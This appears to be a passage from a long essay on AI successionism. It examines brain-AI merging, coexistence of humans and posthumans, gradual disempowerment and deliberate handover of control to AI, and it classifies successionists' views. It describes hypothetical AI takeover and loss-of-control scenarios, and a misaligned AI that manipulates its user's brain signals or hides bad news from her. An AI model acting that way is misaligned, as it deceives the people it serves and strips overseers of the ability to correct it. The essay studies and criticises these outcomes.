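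That is a lot to ask, and a dictatorship with that much power would also be a disaster. But rival states have sometimes agreed to limit weapons that each of them wanted, so it isn't hopeless. Altman's essay also calls for worldwide coordination.

If coordination succeeded, however, the same rules could protect people who had never merged. If companies could be stopped from discarding the human part of a merged lawyer, they could probably be stopped from discarding an ordinary lawyer too. People who wanted to merge might still be allowed to, but nobody would have to merge just to keep a place in society.

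### Merging as an aid to alignment

Musk has also presented Neuralink as a way to make AI safer. According to Muskwiki, an unofficial collection of his views, he wants to keep AI tied to humanity's collective will by letting people express themselves faster. He says only that this may help.

The 10-bit estimate is a problem for this proposal if people have to express every wish deliberately. But an implant could also read signals they don't choose to send. According to Jiang, these could include signs that the brain has detected an error, shifts of attention, and unreported emotions. Suppose an AI is about to close a rural hospital to save money. The AI's user might feel alarmed before she could say why, and the implant could make the AI pause and ask her. With many such signals, an AI might learn much more about what matters to people than it could from their words.

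Her alarm may differ from her considered judgement, though, since on reflection she might decide that a new hospital nearby made the closure reasonable. Jiang argues that a decoded brain state becomes something a person has expressed only when she recognises and authorises it, and she can't do that any faster than she can think. An AI that tried to minimise the alarm itself might also learn to hide bad news from her. Used with care, the signals could help an AI recognise when to stop and ask, which would improve safety.

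The danger is much greater if the implant can also send signals into her brain. A misaligned AI could then calm her alarm directly, or change the values it was supposed to be learning. People should not accept such a connection until they have good reason to trust the AI, so they would have to solve most of the alignment problem first. An implant that only reads her brain signals would be safer and the most useful kind for alignment, but it would do the least to help people keep up because it would give her none of the AI's abilities.

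### When merging avoids, delays or disguises replacement

Merging could avoid replacement if people kept the power to set AI's goals and reverse its decisions, and if global rules prevented others from gaining an advantage by removing the human from the merged system. The merged people would also have to remain the same people, with values they could examine while the AI was switched off. They would not need to be as fast as AI. Implants could make their lives richer and help them understand what they were deciding, but the same legal powers would also protect people without implants.

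Without such rules, merging would at most delay replacement. People would keep their jobs and influence as long as they added something AI lacked, as chess players did for about fifteen years. The delay could still be valuable if people used it to negotiate those rules or make AI safer. It could also be harmful if a society assumed its merged members had solved the problem and stopped working on it.

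Merging would disguise replacement if people kept human bodies and names while AI made every important decision. From outside, that world might look like successful enhancement. Its citizens would have human parents, and they might all say they felt more capable than ever. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even Altman's good outcome would mean the end of our species. That may be right about a merger deep enough to match superhuman AI, but someone who only has a faster link to a chatbot is still an ordinary member of the species.

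Switching the AI off, as the lawyer with the memory implant could do, would help to detect the disguise. Auditors could disconnect a merged minister's AI and show her evidence that a policy was hurting people she cared about. If she then wanted to change the policy, they would reconnect the AI and see what the government did. If the government kept the policy because the AI had changed her view within seconds, the auditors would have to ask whether the AI had given her a better argument or simply altered her mind. If nobody could tell, the minister's presence would be no evidence that a human was in charge.

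## What would happen to people who stay as they are

Merger, uploading and enhancement could continue the people who go through them and still replace everyone else. If a minister merges with an AI, for example, many of the people she governs might refuse the operation or be unable to afford it.

### Coexistence and replacement

Torres uses the term "replacement view" for the position of people who want to create or become posthumans and then let them supplant our species. People who hold the coexistence view accept creating or becoming posthumans but not supplanting our species, so humans who prefer to stay as they are would go on living beside posthumans.

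Torres finds coexistence "totally implausible" because unchanged people would be useless to posthumans and would take a lot of resources to support. Some posthumans might even think it kind to end our species. Torres quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning that superintelligence would kill everyone, asking whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around.

Societies sometimes tolerate people they don't need. About 400,000 Amish live in North America, refuse much modern technology and contribute so little to the economy that their absence would barely affect it. They own their farms, and their numbers double about every twenty years. But the Amish can vote and sue, and their neighbours have the same kind of brain as they do. Humans have treated the other great apes much worse, endangering every species without bearing them any ill will, mostly by hunting them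 and clearing their forests.

Whether posthumans would treat us like the Amish or like gorillas depends partly on what it would cost them to leave us alone.

### The price of sparing the Earth

A civilisation that spanned the solar system could collect most of its energy from the Sun directly. The Earth, with radius R and at distance d from the Sun, intercepts only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output:

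πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is a little under half a billionth, so leaving a gap in the solar collectors for the Earth would cost almost nothing.

Yudkowsky accepts that an AI would have to give up only about half a billionth of its energy for people, but denies that this makes us safe. In a 2024 essay about sunlight, he applied the same fraction to the fortune of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, then about $170 billion, and got $77. Arnault could easily give you $77, but that is no reason to expect him to. Similarly, an AI that cared nothing for people would have no motive to give up even that little energy for them. If it did care, though, very slight concern might be enough, because it would have to give up so little.

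Posthumans would also have to give up much more to spare us at the start. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the planet. A civilisation that kept doubling its energy use would match all of that sunlight after 13 doublings, and would need another 31 to use the Sun's whole output. While confined to the Earth, it could not put solar panels on the fields that people needed for food. So unchanged people would need the most protection early on, before posthumans could expand beyond the Earth.

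Besides using energy, people left to themselves might build a rival superintelligence, so even friendly posthumans might insist on controlling our computers.

### Why trade does not guarantee a living

Some people hope that unchanged humans could always earn a living because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a woman can write one contract a day or mend two coats, while a robot can write 1,000 contracts or mend 100 coats. In the time it takes to mend one coat, the robot could write ten contracts, but she could write only half of one. If she mends coats and trades each one for five contracts, she ends the day with ten contracts instead of one. The robot's owner also gains, by giving up five contracts for each coat instead of ten.

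The principle is correct, but it only compares trading with not trading. It doesn't establish whether ten contracts will buy a day's food. The example also assumes that robots are scarce, so mending a coat takes time the robot could have spent on contracts. If owners can build as many robots as they like, and each costs $50 a day to run, the price of mending a coat will fall to about 50 cents, and the woman will earn at most $1 a day.

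Her food may become more expensive at the same time. Feeding one person on a mostly plant-based diet takes roughly 1,000 square metres of cropland. Solar panels on the same plot would supply about 10 kilowatts on average. If a machine that can do her job needs one kilowatt, the plot could power ten such machines. She would have to outbid the owners of all ten for the land, with a wage no higher than the cost of running one.

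Something similar happened to horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 but about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts, and presumably had a comparative advantage in something, but for most jobs their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

### Property, promises and values

Horses owned no pasture, but if the woman owned her 1,000 square metres, she could keep growing food there or live well on the rent from the machines. People who owned land, or shares in the companies that ran the robots, would get richer as AI improved, even if their wages fell to nothing. Many voters seem to want an arrangement like this. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports a survey in which the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Respondents wanted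 the gains shared broadly and equally.

But property rights protect people only if somebody enforces them. Posthumans would have a selfish reason to do so, since a habit of robbing the weak would endanger any of them who might one day be weaker than the rest. They could also enforce property rights only among themselves, as European settlers in America did when they upheld one another's land titles while breaking treaties with Native peoples.

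A treaty with posthumans would be worth more if people negotiated it while they still had something to bargain with, such as control of the factories and power stations. It might also be more credible than a human promise, because engineers could inspect an AI or an upload for any intention to break it. But posthumans could later edit their minds to remove the disposition to keep their word.

Posthumans with good values would protect unchanged people regardless of their bargaining power. The first posthumans would also be our relatives, and an enhanced daughter would probably look after her unenhanced father. But her great-great-grandchildren might feel less attached to his cousins' descendants. General kindness might not be enough either, because a posthuman who thought our lives too sad could decide to improve us against our will. Unchanged people would also need posthumans to respect their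 wish to remain as they are.

Torres is therefore right that coexistence would not happen by default, but "totally implausible" is too strong. Coexistence could last if the successors were committed to it before the first step was complete and that commitment survived every later change to their minds.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose their influence without any posthuman deciding to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how many small decisions to rely on AI, each sensible on its own, could cause this. In Chin and colleagues' summary, humans end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

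Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, songs and ideas spread only if people repeat them, and governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. AI could reduce each kind of dependence. A company whose AI does all the work has no reason to keep workers content. A government that gets its revenue from data centres can ignore a general strike, and if its police are machines, it need not fear that they will refuse to fire on a crowd.

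The losses could also reinforce one another. Rich companies could lobby for laws that favoured automation, and AI-written news could persuade voters that the laws were fair. The loss could be relative, with people's share of power shrinking while their living standards rose. In the worst case it would be absolute, and people could no longer get food or housing.

Voters might elect a government that protected them, but votes count partly because rulers need the voters' cooperation. Several governments funded by oil revenue have been able to ignore their citizens for decades. Norway is an encouraging exception. It was already a stable democracy when companies found its oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when a government stops depending on its people, although Norway's government still needs human officials and police.

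Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting AI's influence, and strengthening human influence. Measurement matters because a takeover may not happen on any identifiable day. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption alone can keep them from achieving their goals.

### Handover

People would drift into gradual disempowerment, whereas in a handover they would give up control on purpose. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco regard a handover as one of the better outcomes. People there constantly discuss the probability of human extinction, and many put it at 10 per cent or higher. When people expect that much risk, she writes, keeping humanity alive already counts as ambitious, and asking whether people would flourish sounds trivial.

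Teslo doesn't see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would have agreed to one. She also found almost no satisfying accounts of how people would remain useful to one another once AI had permanently taken over their work.

She considers the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* the most concrete description of a handover. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. Governments make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. They also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", which is modelled on nuclear deterrence but targets computing power. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

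*AI 2040* calls this course Plan A and describes it as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", although it does try to predict what would follow if governments adopted the plan. In the launch post, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present the scenario as "the least bad plan we currently know of". They do not expect humans to keep effective control if the present race continues. Even if the companies aligned their AIs, a tiny group of people could end up commanding the world's only army of superintelligences.

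Torres says that people in *AI 2040* then willingly hand all power to AIs they consider trustworthy and virtuous. Torres objects that the AIs would build a future for people rather than with them. A handover after ten years of public research would be much less objectionable than one a single company carried out in secret, because governments could see it coming and refuse, but it would be just as permanent.

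Defenders can reply that the alternatives are worse. Mowshowitz dislikes handover, but he considers every other plan he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligence at all. Boaz Barak wants aligned AIs to monitor other AIs and stay ahead of them while people remain in charge. By Mowshowitz's account, that would require a cap on the speed of AI progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Scott Alexander rejects a permanent ban, which he thinks would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". His objection is weaker against a long delay, which Plan A requires.

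People would also have to decide whether to hand control to AIs that keep reflecting on ethics. An essay from the research organisation Forethought warns that AIs that don't might lock in the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century, much as an obedient AI in 1800 might have locked in slavery. This danger is real, but an AI free to revise its values could also conclude that the land would be better used without us. After a handover, people could not correct either mistake, because they would have lost the ability to replace old goals with new ones, which Chin and colleagues consider essential to control.

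| Test | Handover to an aligned AI | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Passes | Uncertain, since people may lose the means to live |
| Personal identity | Passes | Passes for those who survive |
| Lineage | Passes for humans, but the AI in charge is not their descendant | The same, as long as people can afford to have children |
| Inheritance of values | Depends on whether the AI's values stay good | Doubtful, because competition shapes what AI systems do |
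| Control | Fails | Fails |
| Consent | Fails for everyone who objects, and for later generations | Fails, because nobody asks |

Handover does well on the first three tests, but keeping humans as pets could do well on them too. Elon Musk has said that after superintelligence arrives, people will be "like pet Labradors". Labradors often live very well, but their owners decide whether they breed, and over many generations breeders have decided what Labradors are like. An AI with lasting control could do the same to us. Even if it never did, humans would no longer influence events, and a system that was never human would decide the future. Although nobody would have died, that amounts to replacement in the sense that matters for humanity's future.

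### What people say they want

Psychologists have studied uploading more carefully than the other outcomes. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 participants in total. Participants read a story in which a scientist uploads himself neuron by neuron, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. They then rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal".

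In one of the studies, 160 visitors to a Finnish library read versions in which the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The destination made no significant difference to their approval. Across the studies, fans of science fiction and people who were anxious about death approved more. People who valued purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters approved less.

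The same group measured overall approval in a later study, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), by giving a similar story to 1,007 native English speakers recruited online. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.58 among those who thought the soul or conscious personality ends at death, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among those who believed it survives. Weighted by group size, the average is about 4.2, just above the midpoint. Participants who felt more strongly that their lives mattered approved slightly less (a correlation of −0.19).

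About two-thirds of these people were atheists or agnostics, so the sample was not representative. Readers were also told that the scientist wakes up, which assumes that he survives uploading, a point philosophers dispute. And because the story is about one man uploading himself, people could approve of his choice without wanting a society of uploads.

People seem inclined to care about uploads. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports surveys of nationally representative samples of US adults, each with roughly 1,100 people or more. In 2023, respondents rated how much moral concern they thought they should show for 11 kinds of AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. Exact digital copies of human brains scored highest, at 3.43, while complex language algorithms scored 2.90.

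Living under AI is much less popular. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a November poll in which Blue Rose Research asked a representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies describe as success.

| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
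| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Results like these can depend heavily on wording. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, accuses Blue Rose of bias in an earlier survey. The firm highlighted the 69 per cent who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and gave less prominence to an almost even split between optimists (44 per cent) and pessimists (41 per cent) about AI's future. It also showed respondents a political advertisement with a baseless claim that AI would eliminate three-quarters of jobs within five years. These are good reasons not to rely on any single percentage from the firm.

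Other organisations have found similar attitudes. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 68 per cent of Americans use AI for personal purposes, but 45 to 54 per cent oppose any use of it in certain high-stakes decisions. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that people rated extinction, human enfeeblement and concentration of power as the best reasons not to develop advanced AI. The institute campaigns for restrictions, but the Rutgers report found much the same reluctance to put AI in charge.

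Torres writes that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by superintelligence. The Blue Rose figures suggest that a clear majority opposes it, rather than almost everyone, and they cover only Americans, about 4 per cent of humanity. Some supporters of these futures expect other people to approve once they understand the ideas better. The link between reading science fiction and approving of uploading is consistent with this, but people who already like the idea may read more science fiction.

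### When one group's choice closes off another's

The scientist in the upload story mainly puts his own life at risk. Handing the world to an AI puts everyone at risk, so the consent of those who want it is not enough. Many choices fall somewhere between the two. When most families in a town buy cars, shops move to the ring road, the bus company goes bankrupt, and a man who never wanted a car can no longer buy bread without one. Nobody forced him to drive, and his neighbours each made a choice about their own lives, but together their choices took away his option of living without a car.

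Merger and enhancement could work the same way. If hospitals hired only merged doctors, and courts wrote judgments that only merged lawyers could follow, people without implants would still have the legal right to refuse them, but refusing would be much harder to bear.

A fair rule would require more agreement the more a choice took from people who had not made it, and the harder it was to undo. This would be fairer than requiring everyone's agreement, which would let a single objector stop any change, or a simple majority, which would let 51 per cent of people give away the future of the other 49. Someone who wanted a memory implant would need nobody's permission. A country that wanted to let merged workers dominate its professions would have to keep schools, clinics and courts that unchanged people could use, and guarantee them land or an income. Even a very large majority would struggle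 to justify imposing a permanent handover to AI on people who refused it, because they would have nowhere to go outside the AI's control.

Those who refuse would also need some way to enforce the bargain. A guaranteed income offers little protection if the people who pay it can cancel it, so unchanged people would need votes that still counted, or their own territory and machines. They would also need a say before anyone built systems that could overpower them. Teslo objects that companies are now asking everyone to accept perhaps a 10 per cent chance of extinction for a future that most people say they don't want.

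Waiting also harms some people. A woman with a fatal disease might live for centuries if superintelligence arrived in 2030, but die if governments delayed it until 2040. Her death is as permanent as a handover, and she did not agree to the delay either. However, people who survive a delay can still change their minds, and governments could reduce the harm by letting medical research with safer AI continue.

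Consent is hardest to arrange for children. Amish teenagers decide whether to be baptised, and those who choose not to can live like other Americans. A community of unchanged humans could likewise let its children leave and become posthuman when they grew up. The children of posthumans would need a choice too, but a child whose parents had redesigned her mind before birth might have no way to become an ordinary human.

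## Which outcomes successionists endorse

People who welcome a successor to humanity usually describe the successor in some detail but say little about people alive today, so a listener could conclude that humans will retire, merge with the machines or die out. To find out what a successionist endorses, we have to ask which outcome they mean and whether they predict it, tolerate it or want it.

### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgists

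In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis described three positions on building "artilects", his word for godlike artificial intellects. Cosmists want to build them and see doing so as humanity's destiny. Terrans want to prevent this because artilects might exterminate us. Cyborgists want to become artilects themselves by adding machinery to their brains. De Garis expected the quarrel between Cosmists and Terrans to end in a war that would kill billions of people. He still sided with the Cosmists, with obvious misgivings.

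Hugo de Garis did not think Cyborgists could remain a middle party for long. A speck of advanced computing material might process information so much faster than the brain it joined that the human part would hardly count, and Terrans would then see the cyborg as an artilect in disguise. Merged people face a similar problem when they try to keep up with AI.

De Garis's scheme has no category for people who want a handover. Like Cosmists, they want to build an artilect, a godlike machine, but want it to look after humans. The scheme also puts everyone who would build artilects into one camp, whether they hope humans will flourish beside the machines or don't much care.

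### Sutton's two successors

In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argues that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. His argument has four steps: no government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

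The last step in Sutton's argument, from intelligence to power, is the most doubtful. The cleverest people seldom rule, because power also depends on money, allies and wanting it. Sutton could reply that the gap between us and a superintelligence would be more like the gap between chimpanzees and us, and we have far more power than chimpanzees. That is a fair reply, but it assumes that the superintelligence would have goals that require power.

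Even if all four steps are right, they show only that either de novo AI or augmented humans will take over. Suppose someone gives de novo AI a 50 per cent chance of taking over and augmented humans a 30 per cent chance. Succession of some kind is then 80 per cent likely, but displacement by machines is still only 50 per cent likely. The difference matters because, of the two, only augmented humans would pass the lineage test.

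Sutton encourages people to think positively about succession and to be proud of bringing it about. In his account, the universe went from dust to stars, then to planets and then to life, and life is now producing designed entities. Animals and plants copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas the makers of a designed mind would understand it and could change it. He predicts that either digital minds or augmented humans will succeed us, but his reasons for pride apply mainly to digital minds, because a person with an implant is still largely a product of copying.

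He also says that whether to count AIs as part of humanity is "our choice". We could call them our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or decide that they are not us and be horrified. He is puzzled that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice. Patel answers that counting them as human wouldn't settle much, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand power to a generation of Nazis. The label we choose won't change what a successor values or how it treats us.

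Sutton's views on what should happen to living people are milder than his reputation suggests. He wants change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and he suggests that people focus on their own families and goals, which they can influence far more than the fate of the universe. He points out that most people already have no say over nuclear weapons or the conduct of states. He also thinks humanity's record is poor, which makes him more willing to accept change.

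It is hard to see how succession could be both inevitable and voluntary. Sutton's first premise is that people do not agree on how to run the world, so if succession happens anyway, it will happen to many who object. He could consistently say that he predicts succession and only hopes it will be voluntary, but he would then need to explain what those who object could refuse.

### Faggella and the Worthy Successor symposium

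Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports his view that producing one should be the purpose of developing AI. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him writing that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth, and describing a successor that is as far above humans as humans are above rodents.

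Faggella has also drawn up a matrix on which people can place their preferred futures. One axis runs from preserving humanity as it is, through gradual progression beyond it, to what he calls ascension, the creation of minds vastly greater than ours. The other axis is how tightly authorities should control the process. The matrix usefully separates the outcome someone wants from the amount of control they favor, but two people in the same ascension square could disagree completely about whether humans should survive.

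A participant in the forum discussion *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* complains that critics describe Faggella in terms his supporters wouldn't recognise. The complaint has some merit, because Faggella's definition of a worthy successor sets a high standard. He would have no reason to welcome a powerful system that cared about nothing of value. But a successor could meet his definition without keeping any humans alive.

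The speakers at Faggella's 2025 symposium in San Francisco held different views. According to *Wired*, Ginevra Davis doubted that engineers could translate human values into machines and called instead for "cosmic alignment", in which AI would look for deeper values that people have not yet discovered. The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson warned that if value resides in consciousness, building AI before we understand consciousness is a dangerous gamble. Faggella wanted a successor to be conscious and to keep producing new kinds of value. Davis's view might lead someone to favor giving AI more freedom, while Johnson's might lead them to favor delaying its construction.

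Sigal Samuel's definition of AI successionism in Vox, which Torres quotes, is more uniform. She writes that successionists want to hand the world to AI "Even if that means we go extinct". The words "even if" imply that successionists want a handover and would tolerate extinction, not that extinction is their aim.

### Verdon and Page

The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted under the name Beff Jezos, helped found effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. In his 2022 notes on its principles, he argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, he says that one of the movement's goals is to help this process along. He professes no special loyalty to biology and expects that intelligence will have to move to non-biological materials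 to reach the stars.

Uploads would meet that description as well as de novo AI would, so Verdon's notes do not commit him to displacement. They leave the fate of living people almost entirely open. The argument from physics is also bad. Physics also makes cars rust, but that gives us no reason to help them rust. Even if the universe did tend towards a certain future, we would still have to ask whether that future was good.

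Larry Page's view is known only second-hand. In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalls a conversation at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015. By Tegmark's account, which Futurism takes from the Wall Street Journal, Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The word "desirable" makes this an endorsement as well as a prediction. Tegmark also recalls Page's belief that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Neither remark, as Tegmark recalls it, establishes whether humans would continue alongside digital life. Page may have expected them to share in the good outcome, or may not have given them much thought.

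The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the Journal that the people who hold such beliefs are few but occupy "stations of great influence". He described a feeling among them that anyone who favours people over AI can't be trusted on the subject.

### Musk's bootloader

Arena Magazine's *the silicon man* discusses an August 2014 post in which Musk hoped humans were not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that propagating superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". His prediction had hardly changed in twelve years, but he no longer expressed regret about it publicly.

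Many readers thought Musk was calling for humanity's replacement. Among the reactions Torres collects, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally revealed his endgame, and Dean Ball of OpenAI took him to mean that people are building a successor species. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, also understood Musk to be calling this a good fate for humanity. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) more cautiously reported that Musk had recast his old warning while still stressing the dangers of AI.

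Musk's sentence supports less than his critics found in it. Delivering healthy babies is a great result for a midwife, but it doesn't follow that she should die afterwards or that she has no other reason to live. Similarly, Musk may have meant only that, if we are a bootloader, spreading intelligence through space would be a good result. But the metaphor is a problem, because a bootloader, unlike a midwife, has nothing left to do once the main system is running. Someone who wanted humans to flourish alongside AI would have had little reason to choose that metaphor.

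Musk's other remarks help clarify his view, though they are not all consistent. In an undated quotation on organism.earth, he calls people the bootloader for AI but also says that merging with AI is the best case. Two weeks after the October post, he discussed superintelligence with his biographer Walter Isaacson. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese digest of the interview, he said that people could not keep control of something so much more intelligent than they are, and that it would treat them the way people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. He hopes to make AI curious and devoted to truth, so that it finds human civilisation worth keeping.

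Taken together, these remarks suggest that Musk expects people to survive without being in charge. Like a handover, that would be replacement without extermination.

### People who want to become the successors

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the singularity, wants humans to continue and become something greater. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expects tiny machines in the brain to connect people to computers, and the non-biological part of their thinking to grow until it far exceeds the biological part. He insists that the resulting civilisation will still be human, because he defines our species by its urge to go beyond its limits.

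Kurzweil's definition of being human as having the urge to go beyond one's limits is too broad. An AI built from scratch that kept improving itself would count as human, even if it had killed everyone. Kurzweil plainly does not want that, so he would do better to rely on lineage, or on the memories and values that merged people would carry with them.

Altman and Amodei belong in the same broad group. Altman argues for merging as a way to survive beside AI, and Amodei hopes for longer lives and greater intelligence. Amodei is harder to classify. Zhou objects to his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* because it describes a future in which AI does everything essential while people enjoy the benefits, and mentions a 2023 Anthropic slide describing a "utopia ruled by God in a box". Williams does not believe Amodei's denial that he wants a handover, partly because of what other leaders at Anthropic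 have said. The slide and the other leaders' statements are good evidence about the company but weaker evidence about what Amodei himself endorses.

The table classifies each person by what they have said or written, except for Page, whose view Tegmark reports, and an engineer whom Teslo quotes without naming.

| Speaker | Outcome | Predicts, tolerates or wants | Living humans |
|---|---|---|---|
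| De Garis | Displacement by de novo AI | Predicts a war over it, and wants it with misgivings | May be exterminated, a risk he accepts |
| Shiller | Displacement by conscious machines | Wants it, if the machines live much better lives | Live out their lives and have few or no children |
| Faggella | Displacement by a posthuman intelligence | Wants it, if the successor is worthy | Step aside, with no guarantee of survival |
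| Page, as Tegmark recalls | Digital life, kind unspecified | Wants it | Not mentioned, though he expects a good outcome |
| Verdon | Non-biological intelligence, which could include uploads | Predicts and wants it | Left open |
| Sutton | De novo AI or augmented humans | Predicts either, and urges people to welcome it | Should face only voluntary change |
| Musk, October 2026 | Superintelligence that spreads to the stars | Predicts it and calls it success | Survive without control, according to his later interview |
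| Alexander | Handover | Wants it, if the AI is fully aligned | Live in a world that the AI arranges |
| The engineer in Teslo's essay | Handover | Predicts and tolerates it | Survive, he hopes, under a benevolent AI |
| Kurzweil | Merger and uploading | Predicts and wants both | Become the successors |
| Altman | Merger | Wants it as a way to avoid displacement | Survive by merging |
| Amodei | Enhancement, perhaps uploading | Hopes for it, and warns of risks | Live longer and may become more intelligent |

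Shiller is the only one of the twelve who argues outright that the human species should end, and he rules out force. De Garis and Faggella would accept human extinction for the sake of something greater. Page, Verdon and Musk praise the successor without specifying what should happen to humans, so classifying them firmly as for or against human extinction goes beyond what they said.

### Whether both camps favour extinction

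Torres calls both people who want AI to displace humanity and people who want to become posthuman pro-extinctionist. Torres thinks the term "AI successionism" is misleading because it draws attention only to the first group. Torres expects the two groups to argue increasingly in public about which kind of extinction is best, while hardly anyone asks whether extinction is good.

This reading is useful because someone who learns that Altman rejects displacement might wrongly conclude that he wants humans to continue much as they are, although he has signed up to have his brain digitised. Torres is also right that a person can oppose one kind of replacement in order to secure another. Someone who opposes an AI takeover so that uploads can take over instead isn't defending people who want to remain biological.

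But Torres uses "extinction" for both a massacre and a peaceful change in which everyone's descendants become posthuman. Torres also applies the label to some people, such as Amodei, because of where their plans would probably lead. That may be sound as a warning, but people don't necessarily endorse the likely results of their plans. Someone who supports a motorway to shorten his journey is not in favour of the extra accidents, even if he ought to have thought about them.

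In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) thinks transhumanists are much closer to ordinary humanists than either group is to antihumanists, environmental thinkers who believe the Earth would be better off without people, since humanists and transhumanists both want human achievements to last. He sees a false symmetry in the critic Adam Kirsch's book *The Revolt Against Humanity*, which pairs transhumanists with antihumanists as movements that look forward to a world without us. He adds that most transhumanists alive today regard the extinction of ordinary humans as neither necessary nor desirable.

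He argues mainly from biology that new forms of life need not end the old ones. Simple cells without a nucleus, such as bacteria, thrived after complex cells evolved, and found new places to live inside and around them. Birds diversified while mammals spread. So even if AI or enhanced people are the next step in evolution, it doesn't follow that they will exterminate us.

That refutes the claim that succession must mean extinction, but his examples are less comforting than he suggests. Bacteria survived partly because they could live where larger organisms couldn't, on food that larger organisms didn't want. Several other kinds of human, our closest relatives, competed with our ancestors for much the same land and prey, and all of them are extinct. Posthumans and unmodified humans could easily want the same land and energy, which would make those extinct humans a better comparison than bacteria.

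Ćirković also distinguishes disappearing from being transformed. He takes disappearing to mean vanishing without trace, and he does not think the word applies to people who change into something that keeps human values, knowledge and creativity and adds to them. The distinction is sound, and Torres's use of "extinction" obscures it. But Ćirković describes a transformation that turns out well, and gradual enhancement might not.

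An outcome can be partly replacement and partly transformation, as the Neanderthals show. In Patel's interview, Sutton wonders whether we might be to our successors what Neanderthals were to *Homo sapiens*. Neanderthals were mostly a separate branch that died out around 40,000 years ago, but some of them had children with our ancestors, and people whose ancestry lies outside Africa owe roughly 2 per cent of their DNA to them. Neanderthals were therefore mostly replaced, and only to a small degree transformed into us. If a few people merged with AI and everyone else died out, a similar trace of humanity would remain, and the merged few might sincerely describe the outcome as humanity's transformation.

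Ćirković defends the transformation of humans, then extends his reassurance to AI built from scratch by quoting Hanson's claim that AIs will be our descendants. The case for transforming humans doesn't support that extension, which needs a separate argument that such machines can be our offspring. That argument works only for AIs with something like an upbringing among us.

### Mild premises and severe conclusions

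Kulveit thinks successionists often make a motte-and-bailey argument. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel coined this term for advancing a bold claim, retreating to a modest one under attack, and returning to the bold claim once the critics have gone. The successionists' bold claim is that the forms of succession likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. Their modest claim is that some form of succession may happen one day and might even be desirable.

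A speaker might tell a conference that we should welcome our successors. When a woman in the audience asks whether he wants AI to kill her children, he is offended and says he means only that people will change over the centuries, as they always have, and that it would be parochial to freeze humanity in its present form. The audience agrees. He then argues that governments should not slow AI companies down, since that would hold back our successors. His modest claim about slow changes to people does not support this policy, which concerns machines that companies may build within a few years.

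A successionist who uses "successor" for both enhanced humans and autonomous AI isn't necessarily being dishonest, since he may not notice when he switches from one to the other. Replacing the word with the specific outcome each time he uses it exposes the switch. His argument might then become "People will gradually enhance themselves, so governments shouldn't restrain the development of autonomous AI," which is unpersuasive.

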